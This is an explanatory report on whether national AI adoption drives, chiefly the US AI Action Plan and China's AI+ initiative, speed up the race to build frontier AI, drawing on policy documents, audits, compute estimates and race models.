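# Government AI adoption drives and the international AI race

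## What is a government AI adoption drive, and how could it speed up an AI race?

A government AI adoption drive is a state programme to raise the use of artificial intelligence quickly through targets, money, orders to public agencies or the removal of rules. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* of July 2025, the United States set out to have the world's most powerful AI systems and to lead in applying them. In August 2025, China's State Council set out in its *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* to raise the penetration of smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

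Governments want wider use of AI for ordinary reasons, such as higher productivity and better public services. The worry is that a national campaign to use AI might also speed up the few companies building ever more capable AI, and many researchers think that building it too fast is dangerous. The campaign might not have this effect, because using AI and building it are different activities, with different people and budgets and only partly the same machines.

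### Using AI and building it

Adoption means actual use, such as a hospital's doctors dictating their notes to an AI system every day. Buying licences that nobody opens doesn't count. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy over time as adoptions add up, for example from one ward to the whole hospital and then to most hospitals in the country. Sarah Friar, an executive at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said in the company's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that firms follow the same pattern, starting with one team or workflow and extending use to other departments as quality and cost improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by over 100 independent experts, found that general-purpose AI had spread unevenly across countries, though faster in some places than many earlier technologies.

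A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 range had Sol at the top and Luna at the cheap end, at $0.20 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Much everyday adoption, such as sorting customer complaints, needs only a model like Luna. This is the main reason to think that a state could promote AI use without promoting frontier models.

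Developers make a leading AI model by training it on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference is running the finished model for users, such as when it produces an itinerary for someone planning a trip. Both training and inference need compute, meaning chips and machine time. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* (2026), Lennart Heim, a specialist in AI computing power, explained that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, the provider needs close to a hundred times the compute for inference.

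Training and inference have become harder to separate, because models now gain ability during use by working longer on a question, and because developers run models internally to help with research. Heim therefore prefers to separate compute for research and development from compute for serving users, which is the more useful division for judging an adoption drive.

Frontier scaling means building more capable models with more compute, data and research. OpenAI's chip use gives a sense of its pace. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the company used the equivalent of 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and about 1.7 million two years later. In 2025, roughly half of OpenAI's compute went to research and training, which is frontier scaling, and the other half went to serving around a billion users, which is adoption.

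### What makes a contest a race

An AI race is a contest in which each side values being ahead of the other for its own sake and may give up caution to gain speed. Two countries can both move fast without racing. A health ministry that rushes out an AI triage tool because patients are waiting may be careless, but it isn't trying to get ahead of a rival. Two firms that compete hard on price without skipping any safety tests are in ordinary competition rather than a race.

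Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines an actor as racing to AGI if it makes decisions about frontier development mainly to get there before others. The paper adds that racing involves a willingness to trade some safety for advantage.

A simple model shows how wanting to be ahead makes competitors less cautious. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published it in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each competitor has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The competitor with the highest c − s wins, and the winner's s is the probability that no disaster follows. If there is a disaster, everyone receives nothing. Otherwise, the winner receives 1 and each loser receives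 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much a competitor minds that somebody else won.

Suppose that A has capability 0.6, B has 0.5, and both choose safety of 0.9. A wins, with a score (capability minus safety) of −0.3 against −0.4, and B's expected payoff is 0.9 × (1 − e), where e is enmity. If B cuts its safety to 0.75, its score rises to −0.25, it wins, and its expected payoff is 0.75. B therefore gains from the cut whenever e is above one sixth. With no enmity, B would rather lose to a careful rival. With e at 0.5, B cuts its safety, and the chance of disaster rises from 10 to 25 percent before A responds. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies more generally, and even a competitor that isn't reckless will take the risk if it minds losing enough.

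An AI race can be a race to build the strongest model or to apply AI earliest or most widely in offices, factories and public services. The kind of race affects where competitors become less cautious. A state racing to use AI puts unreliable systems into hospitals and ministries, while a developer racing to build it tests less before training the next model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would probably deny that there can be a race to use AI. They write in a footnote that a race needs a clearly defined goal and that "there is no GDP race". They think the only plausible goal is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all the others. Adoption has no such goal, because nobody ever finishes adopting a technology.

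This seems too strict. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) pointed out that competitors in a perpetual race still have a reason to hurry, because they want to stay ahead, especially when the gap between them is small. But the objection suggests that a race to use AI should normally be milder. Askell and colleagues also noted that the pressure to cut safety weakens when coming first brings little advantage, and late adopters of AI often benefit from waiting. For example, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80 percent on 30 July 2026, so a firm that signed up the next day paid a fifth of what its competitors had paid earlier that week.

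### Three routes to a faster race

Adoption drives could speed up the race to build AI in three ways, through money, alarm and language, and any one of these could happen without the others. Vaintrob (2025) warned of the first two in *The AI Adoption Gap* in April 2025, before Washington or Beijing published its programme.

Adoption helps fund the next model. Customers pay frontier developers, and that income persuades investors and lenders that demand is real. Developers then spend the money on chips and research. Friar described this as OpenAI's business plan: "Better intelligence drives broader adoption. Broader adoption supports more investment." Developers also learn from use where their products fail and how much capacity to order years ahead. As an executive, Friar has an interest in telling investors that growth feeds itself, but outside figures are at least consistent with the account.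 Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) reports that rapid growth in revenue and funding let OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, expand their compute faster than the world as a whole.

Not all adoption pays a frontier developer, though. As Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) recounts, Airbnb's chief executive revealed that the company's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba. Qwen is an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, and a firm that runs it on its own machines need not pay the developer anything. (Chinese developers hope to earn the money back by selling support and integration.)

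If drives speed up the race by bringing frontier developers more money, those developers should gain more income from customers that a drive reached than from similar customers that it missed. They should then also spend more on research compute, not only on chips to serve the new customers. Growth in compute alone would be weak evidence, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2024, before either programme existed, and again in 2025.

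**Alarm.** One state starts an adoption drive, and a second state sees it as a threat and responds. This speeds up the race to build AI only if the second state cares about the first one's use of AI and responds by pushing for stronger models. If it responds with its own adoption drive, the two states end up racing to use AI, and the race to build it may continue at the same pace.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants played a development race. In each round, players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned them more immediately, but it raised their private risk of a setback if they won or tied. Players were clearly more likely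 to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the fullest statistical model, this raised the odds of playing Unsafe to about 1.8 times as high for a player who was level with the rival and had just played Safe. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two full models.

These findings were exploratory. Both preregistered predictions, one about the level of risk and the other about the players' attitudes to risk, failed. The players were also reacting to a rival's dangerous development, which they saw directly. News that schools abroad have started to use chatbots would be much less threatening to a minister. The experiment supports the idea that fear of losing leads people to take risks, but it does not show whether another country's adoption causes that fear.

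Confirming the alarm route would require evidence that officials cited a rival's adoption figures, soon after their release, to justify spending on frontier development that was not already budgeted. If they cited the rival's latest model instead, the alarm came from the rival's progress at the frontier. Two adoption drives launched within weeks of each other are weak evidence, since both governments may have been responding to the same technology.

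**Language** can speed up a race even if no rival reacts to it. Once leaders describe AI policy as a contest that the nation must win, a safety rule looks like help for the other side rather than a domestic trade-off. In the 2016 model, such talk raises e. The argument predates the adoption drives. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* treats this as an early use of China to ward off oversight. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists the Trump administration among the critics of AI regulation who now cite the risk of losing ground.

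People who dislike a rule will use whatever argument works against it. Zuckerberg was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica data scandal and had strong reasons to resist regulation regardless of China, so the quotations are not enough to show that talk of a contest weakens safeguards. Stronger evidence would be a government that drops or delays a safeguard and gives the rival as its reason, while comparable governments that avoid such talk keep theirs. The safeguard must also apply to frontier developers, because scrapping a form that hospitals fill in before they buy software may harm patients but does not lead anyone to train a larger model sooner.

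### Two routes to a slower race

Compute that an AI lab uses to serve customers can't be used at the same time to train its next model. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) represents this tradeoff with the constraint i + x + s = 1 for each lab, where i is the share of compute that serves customers, x is the share for capability research, and s is the share for safety research. If an adoption drive raises i, x or s must fall.

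Gan models how long it would take to get from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months with half of all compute in capability research and 22.1 months with a quarter. Halving research's share of compute adds only about four months because research has diminishing returns (four times the compute doubles the pace) and total compute keeps doubling every six months. These figures are illustrative and cover one scenario. The model also assumes that compute grows at a fixed rate whatever customers do, so it leaves out any speedup from customers helping to pay for chips, as they do in practice.

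Research can gain compute even as its share falls, as appears to have happened at OpenAI. Between 2024 and 2025, research fell to about half of the company's compute, but the total quadrupled. Research therefore had about twice as much compute in 2025 as the whole company had in 2024. A lab short of chips might also take them from safety research, in which case adoption would reduce caution without slowing the race.

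If serving users slows frontier AI development, we would expect developers in a compute shortage to postpone training runs or give researchers fewer chips than before. In the shortage of spring 2026, the visible cuts affected users. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* reports that some heavy users of Claude reached their five-hour limits in 20 minutes, and that OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free up compute for other uses. Research may have lost chips too, but outsiders would have had trouble seeing it.

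Ministers' time, public money and good engineers are limited, so an adoption drive may leave less of them for building the most powerful model. A government that measures success by how many factories use AI may also care less about who has that model. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) urges Washington to make a similar shift in focus, arguing that power comes from deploying AI at scale and with public trust. Brookings describes Chinese developers as already competing on efficiency, adoption and the integration of AI into physical products, with less talk of AGI than in the United States.

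It is hard to draw lessons from China, however, because its developers are also rushing to build world-class models, and Brookings attributes their different emphasis partly to American export controls, which deny them the chips they would need to compete on compute. A country that lacks the means to compete at the frontier may turn to adoption for that reason alone. Better evidence would come from a country that had the means to do both, if public money and skilled people moved from training frontier models to applying existing ones after a drive began, and private investors did not fill the gap.

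## What does the United States do to spread AI, and how does it tie this to the frontier?

The United States has the means to build frontier models and spread AI at the same time, and its AI Action Plan sets out to do both. The White House opened the plan by stating that "America is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure (chiefly data centres, chip factories and power), and international diplomacy and security.

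The White House, though, sees slow adoption as the bottleneck, especially in large, established organisations. The "Enable AI Adoption" section of the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws and policies, describes the bottleneck as "not necessarily the availability of models, tools, or applications". According to the plan, health care is especially slow, partly because people there distrust the technology or don't understand it, and partly because the rules are complicated and there are no clear standards for managing the risks. If this is right, stronger models will do little for organisations, such as hospitals, that haven't started using the current ones.

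### Firms and workers

A regulatory sandbox lets firms try out a product under a regulator's supervision, with some of the usual rules relaxed. The White House wanted sandboxes or "AI Centers of Excellence" around the country, with help from regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medical devices. Participating firms would have to share their data and results openly so that, for example, one hospital could learn from another's trial without repeating it.

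Little has come of this so far. The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, checked the plan's 103 recommendations against the public record up to 27 August 2026. Its *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) mentions sandboxes only in a list of the administration's March 2026 requests to Congress. The National Science Foundation has funded AI testbeds in agriculture, transport and disaster response, but as a research funder it can't relax a regulator's rules.

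The White House also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, to bring together companies, officials and academics in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture to develop national standards for AI systems and measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. This adoption measure fits the White House's own diagnosis best, because a hospital manager considering a triage tool has no accepted standard to judge it by. The government could also use the productivity measurements to judge whether its adoption drive works, which it cannot do by counting licences. The Wilson Center reports no results from either effort.

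The government has gone further on worker training. Under the plan, the departments of Labor, Education and Commerce were to make AI skills a core aim of their existing education and training funds. The Treasury was to clarify that employers may reimburse many AI courses tax-free, and Labor was to pay for the rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI. Labor has since issued an AI Literacy Framework, opened an apprenticeship website and announced about $50 million in reskilling grants, or roughly 30 cents per member of the American workforce. The Wilson Center found much less evidence that workers had yet been trained.

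That is typical of the plan's first year. The audit counts seven recommendations as complete, 54 as partly carried out, nine as in progress and 33 as impossible to verify from public records. Agencies did best on recommendations they could carry out by publishing a document.

The White House also asked a Commerce Department agency to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-weight models, reasoning that many firms have sensitive data they cannot send to an outside provider. Developers often earn nothing from such use, so the measure does little to finance frontier AI development. But the White House also hoped that American open models would become world standards, and said this potential gave them geostrategic value.

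### Frontier models for federal staff

The president can give federal agencies orders that he can't give hospitals. The White House's Office of Management and Budget had already issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) describes them as less of a break from President Biden's policies than the politics suggested. They kept the chief AI officers and yearly inventories of AI uses that agencies had under him.

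Biden's officials applied extra safeguards to AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome affecting people's rights or safety. The new threshold covers AI that serves as the "principal basis" for an outcome, so a tool that sorts incoming threats for an FBI agent to read can fall below it. Brookings was able to match more than 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those in the old category for extra safeguards, 85 percent stayed in the new one, and agencies downgraded 32.

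The Action Plan also called for the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the government's central purchasing, to create a procurement toolbox from which any agency could choose among several models that met privacy and data rules. It called for agencies to ensure, as far as practicable, that every employee whose work could benefit from frontier language models had access to them and training in their use. A June 2026 national security memorandum told agencies to speed up access to advanced models.

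GovExec's *OpenAI to give federal agencies ChatGPT access at $1 per year* (2025) reported that GSA agreed on that price with OpenAI in August 2025, a day after adding ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini to the government's main purchasing schedule. GSA (2025) then announced that all three branches of government could get Claude for a nominal $1. Nine days later, GSA (2025) added a Gemini package at $0.47 per agency. It presented the Claude and Gemini deals as a way to carry out the Action Plan. When Elon Musk's company xAI offered its Grok models at $0.42 per agency, GSA described Grok as the "final frontier model" to join its collection. GSA evidently saw its task as getting the leading models, though adequate ones might have been enough for many staff.

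Deals at these prices can't have paid for the next generation of models. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) gives the old Claude price as $1 per user, not a single fee. Even if all of the roughly 3.5 million federal employees whom the deals reached had signed up, that would have raised only $3.5 million. GSA puts the government's savings from its AI agreements at about $1.4 billion. Agencies saved that much only if they would otherwise have bought the same tools at full price, which seems doubtful.

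The developers gained users instead, and the users came to rely on the tools. FedScoop (2026) reported in August that the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude deals would expire in September and that GSA had announced no plan for what would follow. By October, Wilkinson described agencies as struggling with their dependence on promotional prices.

GSA responded with a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, starting on 1 October 2026, under which agencies pay by the token at half the normal price, with no minimum order. Anthropic followed with a 40 percent discount. Google extended its old price a second time, to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Agencies also began to pay for USAi, GSA's own platform for testing and using AI models (Will, September 2026, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*).

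With this change, federal adoption can bring the developers real income, which may grow faster than the number of users. Tracy Woo of the analyst firm Forrester, whom Wilkinson quotes, warned that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of an organisation's costs. An agency could therefore pay a great deal for a tool that most of its staff rarely open.

Purchasing rules could tie agencies more closely to the frontier developers. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected that GSA's revised draft of a standard contract clause might exclude open-source AI. Excluding it would undercut the plan's support for open models and limit agencies to closed models, most of which come from the frontier developers.

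### How much civilian agencies use AI

Federal agencies listed 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Brookings counts 41 agencies in the latest list and a rise of 69 percent in a year, while GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 56 agencies and a rise of 105 percent. Their 2025 totals are close, and the growth rates differ mostly because GovExec starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, while Brookings' percentages imply about 2,100.

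These lists are a weaker measure of adoption than their totals suggest. Nearly 60 percent of the uses whose stage is known are pilots or have not reached deployment. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI, occasionally more than once. Part of the growth probably comes from clearer instructions on what to report. GSA's figure of 3.5 million employees is an even weaker measure because it counts access rather than use.

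Actual use is also concentrated in large agencies, which reported 211 uses each on average, compared with 48 for medium-sized agencies and five for small ones. The Department of Veterans Affairs had 166 uses in health and medical services, and the Department of Justice had 170 in law enforcement. More than 85 percent of the entries for deployed uses classed as high-impact lacked some of the risk information that the budget office requires, such as what testing the agency did beforehand.

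Civilian agencies, however, account for very little of the potential value of federal AI contracts. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) searched for federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. They found 1,743 for September 2023 to March 2026, under which agencies had committed $7.2 billion, up from $675 million in the previous period. The contracts' potential value, the most that agencies may eventually order, was $91.8 billion. The Defense Department accounts for 98.9 percent of that, leaving about $1 billion for all civilian agencies together.

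A word search of this kind will miss AI that an agency buys as part of a general software contract. The figures also do not show what the Action Plan achieved, since nearly two years of the period had passed before the White House published it. Denford and colleagues treat the growth as support for the plan's first pillar, but it is better evidence that federal buying was already rising and that the rise was mostly military.

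Brookings' interviews with federal technologists suggest that a shortage of people who know AI, risk-averse managers, and slow budgeting and procurement have held back civilian use. Stronger models would not remove these obstacles. In 2024 the government posted 318 technical jobs that mentioned AI skills; from the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026 it posted only 160 full-time ones. The staff cuts of early 2025 came when many newly hired specialists were still on probation and easy to dismiss. Tech Force, which brings engineers into government for two years, had 500 engineers by November 2026, about half its initial goal, according to FedScoop. The Wilson Center cites a finding by Congress's audit office that four agencies, including GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

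### Frontier measures in the same plan

The plan lists four actions under "Enable AI Adoption". The last directs the intelligence agencies, the Department of Energy and others to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that may affect national security. This will not lead American hospitals or factories to use AI sooner. Its place in the list may not be significant, however, because the action before it is also an intelligence task, comparing how far rival states' security agencies have adopted AI, and the drafters may simply have put the two together.

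The AI Action Plan's proposals on data centres matter more. The White House proposed to exempt many data-centre projects from full environmental review, include them in a federal process that coordinates permits for large projects, and open federal land for building them. Adoption is a sound reason to do this, since inference needs data centres too. But the plan doesn't restrict how the data centres are used, so developers can also use them for training. Anthropic, which had reason to welcome both parts, praised the focus on AI infrastructure and federal adoption in a single sentence in *Wide Acclaim for President Trump’s Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House's collection of reactions.

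So far the plan has led mainly to permitting and site selection. According to the Wilson Center, an expansion of a data centre in Richmond was the first such project to enter the permitting process, followed by one in Ohio. The Department of Energy chose four federal sites from 16 it had identified before the plan appeared. The audit found no completed data centre and no additional electricity resulting from the plan, so any boost to frontier scaling from these measures is still to come.

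The White House also promoted frontier AI directly. It called for federal investment in research that could reveal new ways to make AI more capable. In November 2025 the administration launched the Genesis Mission, which GovCIO Media's *One Year Later* describes as an effort to strengthen American leadership in frontier AI through coordinated federal action.

The third pillar extends the adoption drive abroad and aims to get other countries to build on American technology rather than a rival's. The Commerce Department invited groups of companies to propose full-stack export packages, which cover everything from chips to applications. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) recorded 78 applications by July 2026. The department had named no winners by the Wilson Center's August audit, and there was no public sign of financing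 for a selected package.

It named 33 in November. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains that American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments and customers from a menu. The chosen groups get faster export-control reviews, priority when the government refers projects for federal financing, and priority in talks between governments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which President Trump made the government's preferred term for AI in September.)

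Some of these exports depend on the frontier more than others. The software company Salesforce offers business agents that run on its own models and on other companies', and a foreign tax office could use those agents for years without the strongest model on the market. At the other extreme, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement to allow exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar in *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). That many chips could serve a great many users or train very large models. The export programme may change less than its publicity implies. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in June against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. To the extent that the programme approves such deals, it speeds up neither adoption nor frontier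 development.

### Which measures need the newest models?

If frontier developers released no stronger models for two years, some American measures would continue much as before, and others would lose their purpose.

| Measure | Does it need the newest models? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes, sector standards, productivity measurement | No | Hospitals and regulators have plenty of existing tools to test |
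| Worker training | No | People can learn on whatever their employer already has |
| Open-weight models for smaller firms | No | A firm can run last year's model on its own machines |
| Procurement toolbox | No | Agencies can choose any model that meets the rules |
| Frontier models for federal staff | As worded, yes | The order names frontier models, though many tasks don't need them |
| Export packages | Some do | Buyers need a working system, but some will insist on the strongest |
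| Data-centre permitting | Partly | New users need chips, and so does training |
| Intelligence on foreign frontier projects | Yes | Its subject is the frontier |
| Research into new AI methods, Genesis Mission | Yes | These promote frontier development directly |

A small change to the order on federal staff would make the most difference. USAi offers chat, coding help and document summaries. A programmer looking for security flaws in an agency's software may well need the best model available, but a clerk summarising letters does not. If the White House had asked for suitable models instead of frontier ones, GSA could have bought cheap or open-weight models for most employees and kept the newest for the few who needed them. Here the tie to the frontier comes from the order's wording and GSA's choice of suppliers. Different wording would achieve less for data centres, because the same chips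 can do either job.

If no new models came out for two years, agencies would miss out on models that tend to make fewer mistakes and can take on harder work. But rapid progress also makes adoption harder. Federal agencies start planning a budget a year and a half before the financial year begins, and Brookings points out that a pilot launched today may be obsolete before it reaches scale. An agency that could count on the same model for two years would find it easier to budget for it, test it properly and train its staff to use it.

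## What does China's AI+ initiative ask for, and is it part of a race to general AI?

China's AI+ initiative starts with the use of AI, whereas the White House plan opened with a race and treated wider use as one way to win it. The State Council, China's cabinet, set out the initiative in its Opinions of August 2025, which are instructions to every province and ministry despite their modest title. Six parts cover the fields in which officials should spread AI. Another eight cover the support this will require, from data to chips, and the dispute over whether China is racing to general AI is largely about those eight.

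### Six fields and an undefined percentage

The six fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council wants AI to help breed crops, tutor pupils, assist doctors with diagnoses, supervise public tenders and keep lonely people company. Unlike the other five fields, global cooperation is foreign policy. It covers sharing open-source AI, helping poorer countries build their own, and making the United Nations the main forum for AI rules. China has since been setting up a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which had 38 founding members by November 2026, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

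The Opinions contain only two numerical targets, 70 percent for 2027 and 90 percent for 2030, both for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents. The goal for 2035 is that China will have fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and a smart society. Because this goal has no number, it would be hard to show that China had missed it.

Even the two percentages are hard to interpret, because the State Council didn't define what they measure. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the 2027 figure as a "penetration rate" and the 2030 figure as an "adoption rate". These could mean the share of people who use an agent, the share of firms that have one, or the share of new phones with AI built in. The difference is large, because cars, phones, watches and household appliances can all count as smart devices. If phone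 makers put an assistant into every new model, people replacing their old phones could take the country most of the way to 70 percent, and the count would include people who never open the assistant.

The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that coordinates AI+, has since given another penetration rate, above 80 percent for AI in "key industries", as Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reported on 1 December. Xinhua, the state news agency, did not name the industries or say how much AI use counts as penetration, so a steelworks with a single camera that looks for cracks might count. The rate also covers industries rather than devices and agents, so it can't show whether those are on course for 2027.

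### Support that reaches beyond use

The State Council's support measures provide for working models, computing time and decent data, all of which a hospital needs if it wants AI to help read X-rays. But several of the measures would help a developer of frontier models at least as much.

To help developers keep improving their models, the State Council asked for basic research, new underlying architectures, more efficient training and inference, and better tests of capability. Cheaper inference directly helps a hospital that uses AI, while new architectures mostly interest people trying to build a better general model.

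The measure on compute covers AI chips, the software that runs on them and "ultra-large-scale" clusters, in which vast numbers of chips work as one machine. Training a leading model usually takes a great many closely connected chips, whereas developers can serve users from many smaller data centres. The clusters are therefore the part of the Opinions most clearly tied to frontier scaling. The State Council put them in the same paragraph as cheap cloud computing for everybody, which is plainly meant to help people use AI.

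It also promoted open-source AI, and even encouraged universities to give students course credit for contributions. This helps small factories, which can run free models on their own machines, and developers that are behind, which can study what their competitors have released and build on it.

The initiative is vaguest about state money. The State Council called for more public funding, government purchasing that favours AI, and "patient" capital from investors who will wait years for a return. It gave no sums and did not say which companies should benefit, so a patient investor could back a maker of hospital software, a chip designer or a laboratory that aims to build general AI.

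Other support measures have little to do with frontier AI development. The State Council wanted datasets built for particular applications, national pilot bases where firms can test AI, and more tolerance for failed trials. A factory manager who expects to be blamed for a failed trial will not start one, even if a stronger model is available.

### Rivals, general AI and safety

The State Council did not name a rival country in the Opinions, or mention general AI or superintelligence. Its closest reference to a contest was a promise to "take the lead" in integrating AI with the six fields by 2027, which is a goal for using AI. It described AI as an international public good.

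The Opinions may use less competitive language partly out of diplomacy, since the government published them for foreigners to read as well. But it also published its latest five-year plan, which uses much more competitive language, so diplomacy can't be the whole explanation. A simpler explanation is that the Opinions tell ministries how to spread AI, which a ministry of agriculture, for example, can do without having a rival.

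The last measure on the list covers safety. The State Council wanted protection against hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), biased algorithms and "black-box" models whose workings nobody can inspect. It asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and elsewhere for better security assessments and for the use of AI to assess risks to employment. These are mostly dangers of using AI. The State Council set no limit on how capable a model may become, so following every safety instruction would do little to slow frontier scaling.

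### Sector plans and local governments

Ministries have turned the Opinions into plans for individual sectors, which contain many more numbers. The planning agency and the energy regulator wrote one for power, coal, oil and gas, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). The *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which CSET translated, covers factories. The industry ministry announced a plan for software in October 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026).

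| Sector | Deadline | Some of the targets |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 2027 | At least five specialised large models in deep use, ten demonstration projects, 100 technical standards |
| Manufacturing | 2027 | Three to five general-purpose models in deep use, 1,000 industrial agents, 500 typical applications |
| Software | 2028 | AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software firms, 100 flagship agents |

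China also has a plan for AI in education. In June 2026, eight departments issued guidelines on AI in consumption, which cover areas including elderly care, retail and logistics, according to Caixin's *China Rolls Out Sweeping Plan to Boost AI-Driven Consumption* (2026).

Many of the targets count things that officials can launch or select. A ministry could approve 1,000 factory agents without knowing whether anybody still used them a year later. The software target is better because it counts firms where the platforms are running, but it doesn't measure how much their programmers use them.

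Models a year behind the best in the world could probably meet the manufacturing plan's target of three to five general-purpose models for the whole sector. But the plan also calls for a "secure and reliable supply" of core AI technology by 2027. In practice that must mean chips and software that a foreign government can't cut off, and Chinese developers could also train frontier models on those chips.

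Much of the work falls to local governments, which the State Council told to adapt AI+ to their own conditions. Chongqing, a south-western municipality, is prioritising robots and industry-specific agents. In Jinan, an industrial internet company is building a pilot base for factory software, where it plans 20 demonstration projects that other firms can copy.

Local enthusiasm has also been expensive. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said local officials had hurried to build data centres to meet digitalisation targets, often without checking whether there was enough demand or power. Beijing now wants to decide where new capacity goes and to move firms and agencies from their own machines to shared cloud services. If it succeeds, the same chips will serve more users. Frontier developers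 may also be able to train models on some of the chips that now sit unused in provincial data centres.

The results reported so far come mainly from officials and state media. Xinhua counts more than 30 national pilot bases. China Daily reports more than 10,000 advanced smart factories, which use AI to inspect products, monitor production and diagnose faults. Neither outlet gives the number of factories that existed before August 2025, so the total doesn't show how many AI+ has added. These counts also don't measure how much more the factories produce.

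Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's development research centre, told China Daily that the main obstacles to large-scale use of AI in manufacturing are strict demands for data and reliability, the variety of production lines, and cost, rather than the models themselves. The White House said much the same about American organisations. If Yang is right, a race to general AI would do little for most Chinese factories over the next few years.

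Rules can also be an obstacle, but Chinese regulators have moved quickly. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, explained in the DigiChina forum that driverless cars can't leave the laboratory until the law allows them on the road. Regulators set aside zones for trials and worked out liability, insurance and technical standards as they went. Robotaxis now run in more than 20 Chinese cities. These trials began well before AI+, but they are the kind of testing that the American plan's regulatory sandboxes were meant to allow.

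### General AI in the five-year plan

In March 2026 the government published its *15th Five-Year Plan*, which runs to 2030. The plan repeats the AI+ programme in a separate box and aims to "seize strategic advantages" in the industrial use of AI. Unlike the Opinions, it also calls for "actively exploring pathways towards general AI", in a passage on algorithms.

Analysts disagree about what that phrase commits anyone to. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, a writer who co-edited the DigiChina forum, argued in effect that the plan doesn't quite mention it, because the Chinese term translates as "general-purpose" AI. That term describes the range of tasks a system can handle, whereas Americans usually use AGI to mean a system with human-like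 intelligence. She added that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, omits the subject, and she took "pathways" to mean a goal for later.

The term is probably ambiguous enough for both readings. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one commenter noted that it had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. Another answered that a five-year plan counts for more, because the promotion of provincial leaders usually depends on its priorities. That is a fair point about five-year plans, but it has less force here because exploring a pathway gives a provincial leader no obvious result to show Beijing, unlike building a pilot base or smart factories.

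Costigan called the phrase the closest the planners came to mentioning AGI. They came close in one other place, a list of brain science projects that included building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". So the state does intend to fund some research aimed at general intelligence. It listed that research alongside work on brain disease and set no deadline for it.

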